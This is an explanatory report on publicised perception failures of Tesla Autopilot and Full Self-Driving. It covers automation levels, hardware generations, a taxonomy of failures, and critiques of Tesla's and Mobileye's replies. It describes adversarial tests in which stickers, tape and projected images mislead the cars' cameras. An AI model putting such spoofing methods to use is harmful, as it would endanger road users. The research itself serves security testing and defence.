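# Publicised perception failures of Tesla Autopilot and what they show about the reliability of driver assistance

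## What is Tesla Autopilot, and in what ways can its perception fail?

Tesla Autopilot is a driver assistance system that keeps a car in its lane and matches its speed to the surrounding traffic. Tesla announced the first hardware for it in October 2014 and released the steering software a year later. The company also sells a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which changes lanes, makes turns and handles city streets. Neither system makes the car autonomous, so a human driver has to watch the road and stay ready to take over.

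Both systems depend on perception, which turns sensor data into a description of lanes, signs, vehicles and free space. Since 2016, researchers, video makers and crash investigators have published cases in which that description was wrong. In one, a strip of tape on a speed limit sign led a car to register a much higher limit. In another, a car on Autopilot drove under a white trailer in Florida, killing its driver. The cases differ in what failed and in how old the equipment was, and a finding about a camera from 2014 may have little relevance to a car built in 2026.

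### Level 2: the system steers, the human drives

The car industry rates driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, using a scale launched in 2014 by SAE International, a standards body for engineers. For the person behind the wheel, the important boundary is between Level 2 and Level 3. Up to Level 2, that person is driving, even when not steering or using the pedals, and "must constantly supervise", according to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public education handout. From Level 3 upwards, the person is not driving while the feature is on.

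A Level 2 system controls speed and steering continuously, but only under certain conditions. SAE Update (2022), the standards body's magazine, lists the typical conditions as free-flowing traffic on interstate-type roads in fair weather. An online vocabulary entry, *level 2 driving automation*, adds the expectation that a human driver "completes the object and event detection and response". NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla from the US road safety regulator, defines this task as monitoring the driving environment (detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events) and then responding appropriately.

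The definition of Level 2 allows for incomplete perception. A car that fails to detect a parked truck still meets the definition, because the driver is supposed to notice what the system misses.

Automatic emergency braking is separate from Autopilot, and Teslas have it whether or not Autopilot is on. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes warning systems from its levels of driving automation and notes that cars at any level may have crash avoidance features. A video in which a Tesla hits a dummy may be a test of emergency braking, of Autopilot or of FSD, so the result for one does not necessarily hold for the others.

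Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which sets the speed, with Autosteer, which holds the lane. Tesla designed Autosteer for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic, and tells drivers not to use it where the markings are absent, faded or ambiguous. The car checks that the driver is attentive by measuring the torque their hands apply to the steering wheel and by using a cabin camera. A driver who repeatedly ignores the car's warnings cannot use Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

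Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* presents FSD as a system for "any type of roadway, including residential and city streets", and a driver can engage it at any speed below 85 mph (137 km/h). Its perception has to handle roundabouts, oncoming traffic and people crossing the road, all of which are outside Autosteer's intended use.

Tesla has recently changed the names and packaging of its driver-assistance systems. In January 2026 Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had removed Autosteer from new vehicles, after including it on every car for nearly seven years. Most American buyers who want the car to steer must now subscribe to FSD at $99 a month (Edmunds, *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States*), while Europeans still get basic Autopilot with a new car. Tesla also renamed FSD in Europe, to Tesla Assisted Driving, after German authorities called the old name misleading (Lambert,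 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Customers' cars still need a supervising driver. Tesla now aims to change that in the second quarter of 2027, but only for owners who add their cars to its robotaxi fleet (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

### From camera frame to brake

Tesla does not publish a full description of its software, but systems of this type have traditionally worked through a common sequence of steps, which can be illustrated with a single camera frame. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph) towards a van that has stopped in its lane.

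The camera's image reaches the computer as a grid of numbers. An object detector, which is a neural network trained on labelled pictures, draws boxes around the objects it detects. It gives each box a label, such as "vehicle", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score depends on how well the pixels match what the network learned for that label, so an overturned truck can score low even in clear weather. The software treats any object that scores below a set threshold as absent.

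Because single frames are noisy, the software then tracks objects by linking detections over time, and estimates where each object is and how fast it is moving. It typically waits for several detections before it accepts a new object, and it keeps tracking an accepted object through a few missed frames by predicting its position. A planner uses the tracked objects, the lane and the speed limit to choose a path and a speed, and sends commands to the steering and brakes. The driver is the final stage and can override the system.

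Some invented figures show what a weak score does. Let the camera supply 20 frames a second, so that the car covers 1.5 metres per frame. Let the threshold be 0.50. The tracker accepts an object after three consecutive frames above the threshold and drops it after five consecutive misses. The car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which from this speed takes 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 metres. In the first eight frames the van scores:

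0.55, 0.58, 0.44, 0.39, 0.46, 0.62, 0.70, 0.76

The third, fourth and fifth scores fall below the threshold, so the count starts again and the tracker accepts the van at the eighth frame instead of the third. The car travels 7.5 metres during this quarter-second delay. If the van came into view 120 metres away, the car still has 108 metres in which to stop, and the driver will notice nothing. If the van came into view at 80 metres, perhaps round a bend, acceptance at the third frame would have left 75.5 metres, which is just enough to stop. Acceptance at the eighth leaves 68 metres, and the car hits the van at about 9 metres per second (33 km/h). The same three weak frames would have made no difference if they had come after the tracker accepted the van, because it takes five misses for the tracker to drop an object.

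When a detector loses an object in some frames, whether the car hits it depends on how long the loss lasts, when it happens and how far the car is from the object. Showing that a detector loses an object in some frames is therefore not enough to show that a car would have hit it.

Engineers could lower the threshold to 0.35, and the system would then detect the van in all eight frames. But it would also mistake more shadows, reflections and bridges for vehicles, and the car might brake for them. Drivers call this phantom braking, a sudden slowing in ordinary traffic with no obstacle ahead. The tracker has a similar trade-off, because waiting longer before accepting an object filters out more flickers but delays the response to real vans.

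Two developments complicate this account for newer cars. Tesla has added what it calls an occupancy network, which uses camera images to estimate which parts of the space around the car are filled. It may therefore register an object even if the system cannot recognise what the object is. According to Teslarati's *Tesla replaces ultrasonic sensors with Tesla Vision*, FSD was already using this network in 2022. Tesla also described version 12 of FSD, which reached customers in 2024, as a single network that runs from camera images to driving commands. Outsiders cannot identify where perception ends and planning begins in such a design, although the network still has to detect a van from the pixels.

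### Hardware generations

Tesla has changed Autopilot's sensors and computer several times, and most published findings apply to a single generation of this hardware. The table lists the main generations.

| Generation | Cars built | Sensors | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HW1 | September 2014 to October 2016 | One forward camera, forward radar, 12 ultrasonic sensors | Mobileye EyeQ3 |
| HW2 | From October 2016 | Eight cameras, forward radar, 12 ultrasonic sensors | Nvidia Drive PX 2 |
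| HW2.5 | From August 2017 | As HW2, with radar from a different supplier | Nvidia, with a second processor |
| HW3 | From spring 2019 | Eight cameras; radar and ultrasonic sensors at first, later dropped | Tesla's own FSD chip |
| HW4 | From January 2023 | Higher-resolution cameras; the software uses cameras alone | Tesla's second-generation FSD computer |

HW1 was the only version whose vision came from Mobileye, a supplier whose chips many other carmakers also used. Tesla's announcement of October 2014, which Electrek reproduced, lists the radar, the single camera and the 12 ultrasonic sensors, which reached 16 feet (about 5 metres) around the car. Stumpf (2020), in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, dates the Mobileye period from September 2014 to October 2016. The two companies fell out publicly after a fatal crash in 2016, and Tesla then developed its own vision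 software. SiliconANGLE's *Tesla now installing self-driving hardware on all new vehicles* (2016) reported that the next cars had eight cameras with a range of up to 250 metres, plus a radar that Tesla said worked through heavy rain, fog and dust.

Tesla later removed the radar in stages. The change began in May 2021 with Model 3 and Model Y cars built for North America, according to the company's website, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (2021). Model S and Model X followed in 2022, according to Tesla. Motor Authority dates the North American change to mid-February and reports that cars for other markets kept radar for longer. Tesla then removed the ultrasonic sensors from new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America, Europe, the Middle East and Taiwan in October 2022, with Model S and Model X due to follow in 2023, as IoT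 World Today's *Tesla Removes Ultrasonic Sensors From Autopilot* (2022) reported from a Tesla support page. Tesla calls the camera-only system Tesla Vision.

The sensors a Tesla uses can depend on its software version, so its build date is not enough to identify them. Tesla's *Disable Front Radar Sensor* (2023), a bulletin for repair shops, explains that Model S cars from 2021 and 2022 switched from radar to camera data with software version 2022.20.9. The radar was still in the car, but the software ignored it. Early HW4 cars had higher-resolution cameras than HW3 cars, but for about two years the software shrank their images to the HW3 format. FSD only began to use the full resolution with version 13 in December 2024. Test reports therefore need to state both the hardware generation and the software version, but many of the published videos give only one or neither.

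### Four kinds of perception failure

The system's description of the scene can differ from the actual road in three ways. It can fail to register something that is there (a missed detection), register something that is not there (a false detection), or register an object but give it the wrong meaning, such as the wrong number on a speed sign (a misreading). Tesla has long warned owners about much the same range of errors. In an older Model 3 manual, it tells drivers to expect "unnecessary, inaccurate, invalid, or missed warnings" from the collision avoidance features.

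In degraded sensing, glare, fog or dirt leaves the cameras with too little information, which can lead to any of the other errors. It deserves its own category because the system can detect the problem and warn the driver, a function called degradation detection. According to Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, an obstructed or blinded camera in a Model 3 should bring up a message on the touchscreen, and the self-driving features may become unavailable. Degradation detection does not always cover every camera. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection* concerns a recall to add it for the cameras in the pillars between the front and rear doors. Tesla maintained that other cameras overlapped with these and that a blocked pillar camera alone posed no unreasonable risk.

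NHTSA's current investigation of FSD centres on this function. The regulator counts visibility as reduced only when the car cannot clear the cause itself, so ordinary rain (cleared by wipers) and darkness (lit by headlights) may fall outside the definition, while fog and airborne dust fall within it. The alleged defect is a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". A car whose cameras see poorly in fog meets that description only if it also fails to detect the problem or to warn the driver properly.

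Each kind of failure can happen by accident or be caused deliberately. An adversarial alteration is a change to the scene intended to make a perception system misread it, miss an object, or detect one that isn't there. The change usually doesn't confuse a human observer. When researchers at the security company McAfee taped over part of a speed limit sign, they looked for versions that a person would still easily read as 35. The deliberate column below also includes staged tests, such as artificial fog, meant to find out how the car would respond.

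| Kind of failure | Deliberate | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | Video maker Mark Rober's painted wall (Autopilot, 2025) | Crash with a white trailer at Williston, Florida (HW1, 2016) |
| False detection | Projected pedestrian, Ben-Gurion University researchers (HW2.5, 2020) | Phantom braking complaints after Tesla dropped radar |
| Misreading | McAfee's taped speed limit sign (HW1, 2020) | Yellow traffic light misread in sun glare (FSD, one owner's report) |
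| Degraded sensing | Rober's artificial fog (Autopilot, 2025) | Nine crashes in NHTSA's reduced-visibility investigation (FSD) |

The evidence in these cells varies widely in quality. The McAfee result comes from a controlled test, and Stumpf notes that a 2020 model-year Tesla passed it. The traffic light entry comes from a single Reddit post, which InsideEVs relayed in *'All This Just For a Waymo To Drive Better'*. The phantom braking entry rests on complaints to the regulator, and Green Car Reports cited only "some sources" for the link with the missing radar.

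Some cases would fit in more than one row. Rober's wall carried a picture of the road ahead, so the car arguably misread it as open road, but it is listed under missed detection because the car drove into an obstacle that was there. The traffic light in the glare involved both a degraded image and a wrong colour. Stumpf recounts that in 2019 Tencent Keen Security Lab, a Chinese research group, made a newer Tesla change lanes by putting small stickers on the ground, which could count as either a false detection of a lane line or a misreading of the stickers. The column a case falls in matters more than the row, because the sun is low twice a day, but a sign has tape on it only if someone put it there.

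### Planning errors, inattention and break-ins

A car can also perceive everything correctly and still do the wrong thing. If it accurately tracks an oncoming car but turns across its path anyway, the error is in its planning. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* lists perception and planning problems together. Unprotected turns across fast traffic, multi-lane turns and merges are largely planning problems, while debris and cargo that protrudes from a vehicle are primarily perception problems.

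Perception failures and planning failures are hard to tell apart from outside the car, since both end in the same swerve or collision. Internal records can help distinguish them. For each crash in its investigation, NHTSA has asked Tesla for the vehicle's video, a recreation of what the screen would have displayed to the driver, and a graphic of the path the system had planned. A pedestrian missing from the system's picture of the scene suggests a perception failure, while a planned path that runs through a pedestrian the system did detect suggests a planning failure. Bystanders' footage and most owners' videos contain no such record, so diagnoses based on them call for caution.

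Driver inattention is a separate failure, but at Level 2 it often accompanies a failure of the system. If the system misses a truck, the car crashes only if the driver also misses it or reacts too late. Investigators can therefore find both causes in the same crash, and evidence that the driver was distracted does not rule out a perception failure. Drivers can also react late without being careless. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes under investigation may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD's ability to detect hazards, or that they had to intervene.

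Breaking into the car's computer is an ordinary computer security problem. At a hacking contest in 2019, two researchers won a Model 3 by getting in through its web browser, an attack that did not involve its cameras. In work from the same year, Keen Security Lab broke into a Tesla's systems and steered it with a wireless gamepad, and separately misled a Tesla with the stickers. Tesla can close a break-in route with a software patch, but the stickers required no access to the car, and its software was working as Tesla had built it.

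## What happened when researchers altered road signs and lane markings?

In 2019 a Chinese security laboratory used stickers to lead a Tesla onto the wrong side of the road, and in 2020 an American security company used tape to make one speed up. Tesla and its former camera supplier, Mobileye, replied that the scenes were artificial, that a human could have made the same mistake, or that an attentive driver would have coped. These replies are more convincing for some tests than for others.

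### Wipers running on dry glass

Cars traditionally detect rain with an optical sensor that measures how much light the windscreen reflects. Tesla instead uses a wide-angle camera behind the windscreen, and a neural network scores the picture from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of water on the glass. Tencent Keen Security Lab tested this function on a Model S 75 with HW2.5 and software version 2018.6.1 for *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019).

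The researchers began by altering a camera image inside the computer of their own test car. The score for rain rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204, although they could hardly tell the two pictures apart by eye. Nobody can change every pixel of a real scene, so they next showed an image on a television. The car falsely detected rain, and the wipers responded as if someone had sprinkled water on the windscreen.

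Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's reply beside its own summary. Tesla pointed out that the television stood directly in front of the windscreen, which "is not a real-world situation that drivers would face". It added that the automatic setting was still a beta feature and that drivers could always work the wipers by hand. Tesla is largely right. Advertising screens do appear in traffic, as the lab noted, but the lab tested a television, and wipers scraping over dry glass are a nuisance that drivers can stop by switching them off. A person would not have mistaken the television for rain. The lab observed, more usefully, that the older optical sensor does not have this problem, so Tesla had introduced a new kind of error by using a camera instead.

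### A few stickers read as a lane line

The researchers then tested lane detection, first by trying to hide a real line from it. Heavy alterations to digital images worked, while lighter ones hardly changed the detector's output. On a real road, they also made the left-hand line disappear from the car's display, but they judged even the smallest alteration that worked too conspicuous for a driver to miss. They concluded that Tesla's lane detection was robust in ordinary conditions, by which they meant no strong light, rain, snow, sand or dust.

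The researchers suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines, which would explain why it could follow a line from whatever traces remained. So they tested whether it would also detect a line where there had never been one. They stuck a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection and let the Model S cross it on Autosteer. The system interpreted the stickers as a continuation of its lane and drove into the lane for oncoming traffic.

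The two results are consistent. Paint wears off and dirt covers it, so a detector that required complete lines would lose the lane on many ordinary roads. Engineers therefore want it to accept weak evidence, which a few stickers can also provide. If, to use invented scores, a badly worn line scored 0.40 and the stickers scored 0.45, any threshold high enough to reject the stickers would also reject the worn line.

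Telling the two apart takes other information, such as a map or the position of oncoming cars. According to Tencent Keen Security Lab, the tested car steered by the camera's lane result alone. With more information, it could have detected that the false lane led to the wrong side of the road and ignored it. The lab only suspects the explanation about worn lines, because its researchers inferred it from the car's behaviour and did not see Tesla's training data. However, such errors can happen without tampering, as in the Mountain View crash, where worn markings misled a Tesla.

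The gamepad steering in the same report relied on a break-in and was not a perception failure.

Tesla said the stickers were "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be prepared to do so. A spokesperson told FreightWaves that the scenarios all involved surroundings that someone had "artificially altered" (*Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*). Tesla paid no bug bounty for the researchers' report, although the spokesperson praised the time, effort and skill behind it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, publicly commended the lab, according to Pandaily's *Tencent Keen Security Lab Proves Tesla Autopilot Can be Tricked* (2019).

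Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, took Tesla's side in FreightWaves. He called the stickers "more akin to a booby trap" than a bug, and thought it would be extremely difficult to set a proper limit for interference of this kind. He has a fair point about responsibility, since a vandal who moves the cones at a roadworks can also send human drivers the wrong way, and nobody blames the car. But a human driver who saw the stickers would have had no reason to take them for a lane line, and would have crossed the intersection by looking at the road on the far side.

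Tesla's published reply does not mention a better objection, which is that an intersection where the lines stop is well outside Autosteer's intended use. This would have been only a partial defence, since the car allowed the researchers to use Autosteer there. Tesla could not make the same objection for FSD, because crossing intersections without lane lines is now part of that system's normal use. The result does not show whether FSD would make the same mistake.

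### The peer-reviewed follow-up

Two years later, Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021) gave the fullest account of the false lane in *Too Good to Be Safe*, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium, an academic conference on computer security. The title refers to the trade-off above: the detector was so sensitive that it registered marks no driver would have seen as lines. Five of the eight researchers belonged to Keen Security Lab, and the team used the same model of car with the same hardware and software versions as in 2019, so the paper adds detail and measurement but is not an independent replication. The software was also more than three years old when the paper appeared.

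Jing and colleagues first digitally altered camera images from five scenes, including an underground garage and a corner with dirty ground. In every scene, the detector found no lane on the side being tested in the original image, but reported a false one after the alteration. The scenes scored between 108 and 579 on a measure that was higher when the false lane was clearer and the alteration fainter.

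The researchers also put stickers on the ground, drove towards them and recorded 60 frames of the detector's output on the way. The false lane appeared in both bright and dark surroundings, so the effect seen in edited pictures also occurred on an actual road surface.

Finally, the researchers tested whether the car would follow the false lane. At a crossroads, with Autosteer on and an average speed above 40 km/h (25 mph), the Model S swerved as it reached the stickers. It moved 5.1 metres sideways, more than two and a half times its own width, and continued in the oncoming lane. Nobody touched the controls during the manoeuvre.

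The evidence is weaker for the later steps in this sequence. The alterations succeeded against the detector in all five scenes, which is a strong result, though the researchers chose the scenes and selected the best alteration for each. For the crossroads, they describe a single drive and do not say how many attempts they made. That drive shows that the car could follow a false lane into oncoming traffic, but many more drives would be needed to estimate how often this step, the most dangerous one, succeeds.

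Tesla conceded more in its response to this paper than in its 2019 reply. It confirmed that the stickers could change the car's behaviour while Autosteer was on, and again stressed that the driver should pay full attention. It did not mention any plan to fix the problem.

Jing and colleagues propose that the system reject lines that are abnormally small or imply a sudden turn, and that Tesla add altered images to the training data. They also suggest that the steering take account of oncoming traffic, GPS or radar, and that the car warn the driver when a line looks odd. Rejecting small lines would be the simplest remedy, but it runs into the trade-off again, because a badly worn line also leaves only small traces. Checking whether the lane leads into opposing traffic would reject fewer genuine lines, since these should rarely lead there, even when worn.

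### Would an attentive driver have caught the swerve?

Tesla defends the lane result by arguing that the driver should be ready to override the system and can easily do so. Level 2 does require the driver to be ready, but how easily they can override the system depends on how much time they have.

Jing and colleagues argue that the driver has too little time to react. They calculate that the car took 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 metres sideways, and compare this with published reaction times of 1.20 to 1.35 seconds for unexpected events. If both figures are right, the car is in the oncoming lane before the driver can react.

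But 0.918 seconds is too short. They derived it from the car's speed, and at 40 km/h a car covers 10.2 metres in that time. To finish 5.1 metres to the side, it would have to travel at 30 degrees to its original course from the first instant. A real car starts out straight and has to build up sideways speed. With a constant sideways acceleration *a*, it moves ½*at*² sideways in *t* seconds, so covering 5.1 metres in 0.918 seconds requires 12.1 metres per second squared. That is about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, more than ordinary road tyres can provide.

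A firm swerve might reach 3 metres per second squared, at which rate the car would take about 1.8 seconds to move 5.1 metres sideways. A driver who reacts after 1.35 seconds would start correcting when the car was already 2.7 metres off course, which is more than its width. This supports a weaker form of the researchers' conclusion. An attentive driver could probably stop the car from settling into the oncoming lane but might not stop it from entering that lane, and whether it then crashed would depend on oncoming traffic.

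These reaction times may not apply to a supervising driver. A driver may respond sooner if they have both hands on the wheel and feel it turn, or later if they have come to trust Autosteer over many uneventful miles. The experiment cannot show how quickly a driver would respond, because the researchers deliberately let the car continue.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* reports similar results for a lane-centring system not made by Tesla. The researchers used 80 scenarios drawn from recordings of real drives. Their alterations succeeded in more than 97.5% of cases and took less than 0.903 seconds on average, which they describe as well below a driver's average reaction time. They relied partly on simulation to study the consequences, so this work also doesn't show what a driver with hands on the wheel would have done.

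Drivers could also avoid the problem by spotting the stickers in advance. Jing and colleagues concede that a driver who knew about the trick and was watching the ground closely might notice them. They say that people can hardly notice the stickers, but this is their own judgement, and they didn't test it on drivers in any of their six experiments. Even a driver who did notice would need to guess that a car might treat such faint marks as a lane, which is harder to prepare for than a mistake the driver would make.

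### A speed limit sign read as 85

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a misreading that came out of 18 months of research. The company's researchers began in the laboratory with a webcam and their own sign classifier, altering stop signs until the classifier misidentified them. Cars at the time did not act on stop signs, so misreading one would not have changed how a car drove. The team moved on to speed limit signs, which some cars did use.

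The researchers next ran a transfer test, which checks whether an alteration designed against one known model also misleads a different, closed system. They used the Mobileye EyeQ3 camera in a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with HW1. The stickers misled the camera almost immediately. The researchers then removed stickers to find out when the effect would stop, but even when they got down to a single short piece of black tape, the camera still read 35 mph (56 km/h) as 85 mph (137 km/h).

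That last step changes what the test shows. The original stickers were developed on a known model, so their success was evidence that such alterations transfer to other systems. A single piece of tape that changes how a digit looks doesn't require that work, so its success is less evidence of transfer than of how little it took to mislead this particular camera. An accidental version is also easier to imagine, since dirt, damage or graffiti could alter a digit too.

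The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* reports that McAfee tested various styles of sticker on a Model X 125 times over four days. It tried the single piece of tape 43 times, and the camera read 85 in 25 of them, or 58%. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 72%, even if the trials were independent. Every time the camera misread the sign, cruise control set the wrong target speed.

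The misreading mattered only if the camera read the sign first and the driver then switched on Traffic-Aware Cruise Control by tapping its lever twice, which set the car's target speed to the detected limit. McAfee found that this seemed to work only with the first version of that feature. In the company's video, as Stumpf describes it, the car is moving slowly and the display shows 85 when the driver engages cruise control, and the car then accelerates hard. The driver braked at about 50 mph (80 km/h).

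Some coverage overstated the test's result. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reported that both cars had sped up by 50 mph, which is the difference between the two limits. In the video, the car reached a top speed of roughly 50 mph, well short of 85, before the test ended.

The argument about an attentive driver is much more convincing here than it was for the false lane. If a car at 35 mph accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it takes more than 3 seconds to reach 50 mph and about 11 seconds to reach 85 mph, and it stays in its lane throughout. Even at twice that rate, the driver has about 1.7 seconds before the car passes 50 mph. The driver has also just operated the cruise control lever, so is unlikely to be asleep. McAfee itself told The Register that a driver would probably notice the acceleration and brake, and that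 collision avoidance might help prevent a crash. Stumpf adds that the speed limit was only one input to cruise control, and that a vehicle ahead counted for more. The tape could make the car speed on an open road, but it did not disable the car's response to traffic ahead.

### Mobileye's case that a human would have misread it too

Tesla did not answer reporters' questions about the tape. According to MIT Technology Review, however, Tesla acknowledged the findings and said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. McAfee, which had informed Tesla on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October, says both companies were interested and grateful but had no current plans to address the problem on the existing platform. Stumpf estimated that around 50,000 Teslas had the vulnerable camera. Their owners could not easily upgrade because HW1 and HW2 differ too much.

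In a statement to CBS News, reported in *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, Mobileye said that a human could also have read the modified sign as 85. It said that driver assistance systems concentrate on harder problems because regulators determine the fonts on traffic signs. It added that this camera was meant to support human drivers, and that autonomous vehicles would draw on other sources, such as crowdsourced maps.

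The claim about human readers is plausible when someone only glances at a digit, but no one seems to have tested it. McAfee wanted the sign to stay legible, and reports that many people who saw it did not realise it had been altered. This supports the claim less than it appears to, because a person who did not notice the tape might have read either number. A fair test would show drivers the sign for a second or two, at driving distance, and ask them what the limit was.

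Even if some of them did answer 85, they would be unlikely to drive at that speed, because people check a sign against the street they are on. The Register made the same point when it remarked that 85 mph limits "aren't exactly routine". The tested car had no such check, or at least none strong enough to stop it accelerating. In its remark about maps, Mobileye proposed this kind of check for future vehicles, and so conceded that a sign-reading camera should not determine a car's speed on its own.

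Mobileye had used a different standard in an earlier dispute about projected road signs. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* recounts that the company's executives limited "spoofing" to inputs that a human would not recognise as an attack. A piece of tape that many people overlook comes close to meeting that definition. Together, the two replies leave very little that could count against a camera, because Mobileye could answer either that a human would have recognised the fake or that a human would have been misled too.

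McAfee called its work "highly academic". Steve Povolny, who led its threat research, said in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) that anyone was quite unlikely to try this on real roads before truly autonomous vehicles arrived. Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, was more worried. Cummings stressed that a person can interfere with such a car by changing the world around it, without access to its systems, and called for a "vision test" for autonomous cars. The two views are compatible, because tape on a sign is easy to apply but achieves little with a driver at the wheel. Mobileye's reminder that its camera was there to support a human also assumes a driver, so it no longer applies once a car drives without supervision.

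### Newer cameras and Tesla's own sign reading

McAfee also tried the tape on a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, and the tape did not appear to fool it. Mobileye had already told the researchers that its more recent versions handled such cases. McAfee describes this testing as very limited, so the result is encouraging but does not establish how robust the newer camera was. Tesla no longer used Mobileye by then, so the result is not evidence about newer Teslas.

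McAfee could report only that those cars did "not currently appear to support traffic sign recognition at all". If so, they could not misread an altered speed limit sign. They would have to get speed limits from another source, presumably map data, which tape cannot alter but which can be out of date.

This protection lasted about six months. In August 2020 Tesla released software version 2020.36, which used the car's cameras to detect speed limit signs and improve the accuracy of its data on local roads. The detected limit appeared on the display and set the car's speed limit warning, according to the release notes quoted in Electrek (2020). Not Tesla App's *Update 2020.36* lists the feature for HW3 cars. The same notes refer to Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, so by then Teslas had also begun to act on the stop signs that McAfee had treated as harmless.

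Tesla had good reason to add sign reading, since a camera can detect a new speed limit before a map is updated. But the change made misreadings possible again, in a system that McAfee had never tested. The 58% figure from a 2016 Model X does not show how often tape would mislead a later car, and researchers have since tried altered signs on four more recent cars.

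## Can a flat picture pass for a real object, or for open road?

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tested a Tesla with images alone, rather than the stickers and tape used in the tests above. They projected an image of a pedestrian, and later showed a stop sign for half a second in an advertisement on a screen. The car braked both times. The researchers call such images phantoms. In 2025 the American video maker Mark Rober produced the opposite error by blocking a road with a wall that had a picture of the road on it. A Tesla on Autopilot drove through the wall at about 40 mph (64 km/h).

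### Why a camera has to infer distance

A camera records the colour and brightness of the light arriving from each direction, but not how far that light has travelled. With a focal length *f*, an object of height *H* at a distance *Z* makes an image of height

*h* = *f* × *H* ÷ *Z*

so the image fixes only the ratio of height to distance. A pedestrian 1.8 metres tall at 30 metres makes an image of the same size as a 60-centimetre picture of that pedestrian at 10 metres. To get a distance out of the image, the software has to add something the camera did not measure, such as the knowledge that adults are rarely 60 centimetres tall.

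Other distance cues work similarly. On a flat road, an object that meets the ground lower in the image is closer, and lane lines converge as they recede. These cues are nearly always right, but they fail with a picture because it reproduces them. Two cameras side by side also capture slightly different views of a nearby object, but the difference shrinks with distance.

A flat picture can copy how a view looks more easily than how it changes as a car approaches. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, towards a painted wall 60 metres away. In half a second it covers 9 metres, and everything on the wall grows in the camera's image by a factor of 60 ÷ 51, or about 18%. Real hills 300 metres away would grow by only 3%. Video alone therefore contains enough information to distinguish the wall from the real view.

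Whether the software uses that information depends on its training. The Ben-Gurion researchers describe object detectors as feature matchers that learn the outlines, edges and colours associated with a label. They argue that the training pictures contained no projections labelled as fakes. The same reasoning applies to painted roads. In real driving, what looks like open road nearly always is, so training does little to teach a network to measure how fast the hills grow in the image.

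If the software mistakes a picture of a pedestrian for a real one, it makes a false detection, and the car may brake for nothing. It can also mistake a picture of open road for real road, and then it misses the surface the picture is on. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses, would detect only the surface in either case.

### A speed limit sign projected from a drone

The Ben-Gurion group first tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera and small display that owners add to an ordinary car. It is a Level 0 system, which warns the driver but never controls the car. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) drove a Renault Captur fitted with the device through a city while a drone projected a speed limit sign. The display showed a limit of 90 km/h on a street where the limit was 30. In their later workshop paper, *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a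 Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues add that the drone projected the sign onto a building near the passing car.

They also found that the device accepted fake signs in the wrong colours, even in black and white, but rejected all seven wrong shapes, including a triangle and a star. Ignoring colour may be useful in ordinary driving, since dusk and street lamps change the colours of real signs. The projection worked at every hour, though best in the evening and at night, and showing it for a tenth of a second was enough.

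The researchers then projected 21 numbers, most of which no road would use as a limit. The device ignored 15 of them, so the results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that such signs are effective at misleading it. It displayed 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. The software apparently has a fixed list of limits and picks the one that looks most similar. For example, 69 is closer in value to 70 but shares its first digit with 60. This filters out many absurd limits but doesn't protect against a fake 90, which is a normal sign in the wrong place.

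A system needs information from outside the image to detect that. Nassi and colleagues suggested signs with a digitally signed code, or a shared map of all road signs, and noted that someone who faked the car's satellite position could defeat both. They also suggested three-dimensional signs, which a projector cannot imitate but a determined forger could build. Mobileye later mentioned a remedy much like the map in its reply about the taped sign.

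### A projected pedestrian and a Tesla's brakes

A driver can ignore a false number on a display, but the group's next tests included a car that acts on what it detects. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested the Mobileye 630 and a Tesla Model X, first with HW2.5 and later with HW3. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance system.) On a road closed with the local authorities' agreement, they projected an image of a pedestrian onto the surface and drove the HW2.5 car towards it with cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The car displayed a pedestrian and braked to 14 mph (23 km/h).

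The press made the car's reaction sound more dramatic than the researchers did. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a reprint of a WIRED article, describes a Tesla stopping for a pedestrian that appeared for a fraction of a second. The researchers reported that the car slowed by 4 mph for the projected pedestrian. They did not explain why it did not slow down more. The detection may have faded as the car approached, since they mention elsewhere that headlights wash out a projection in front of the car.

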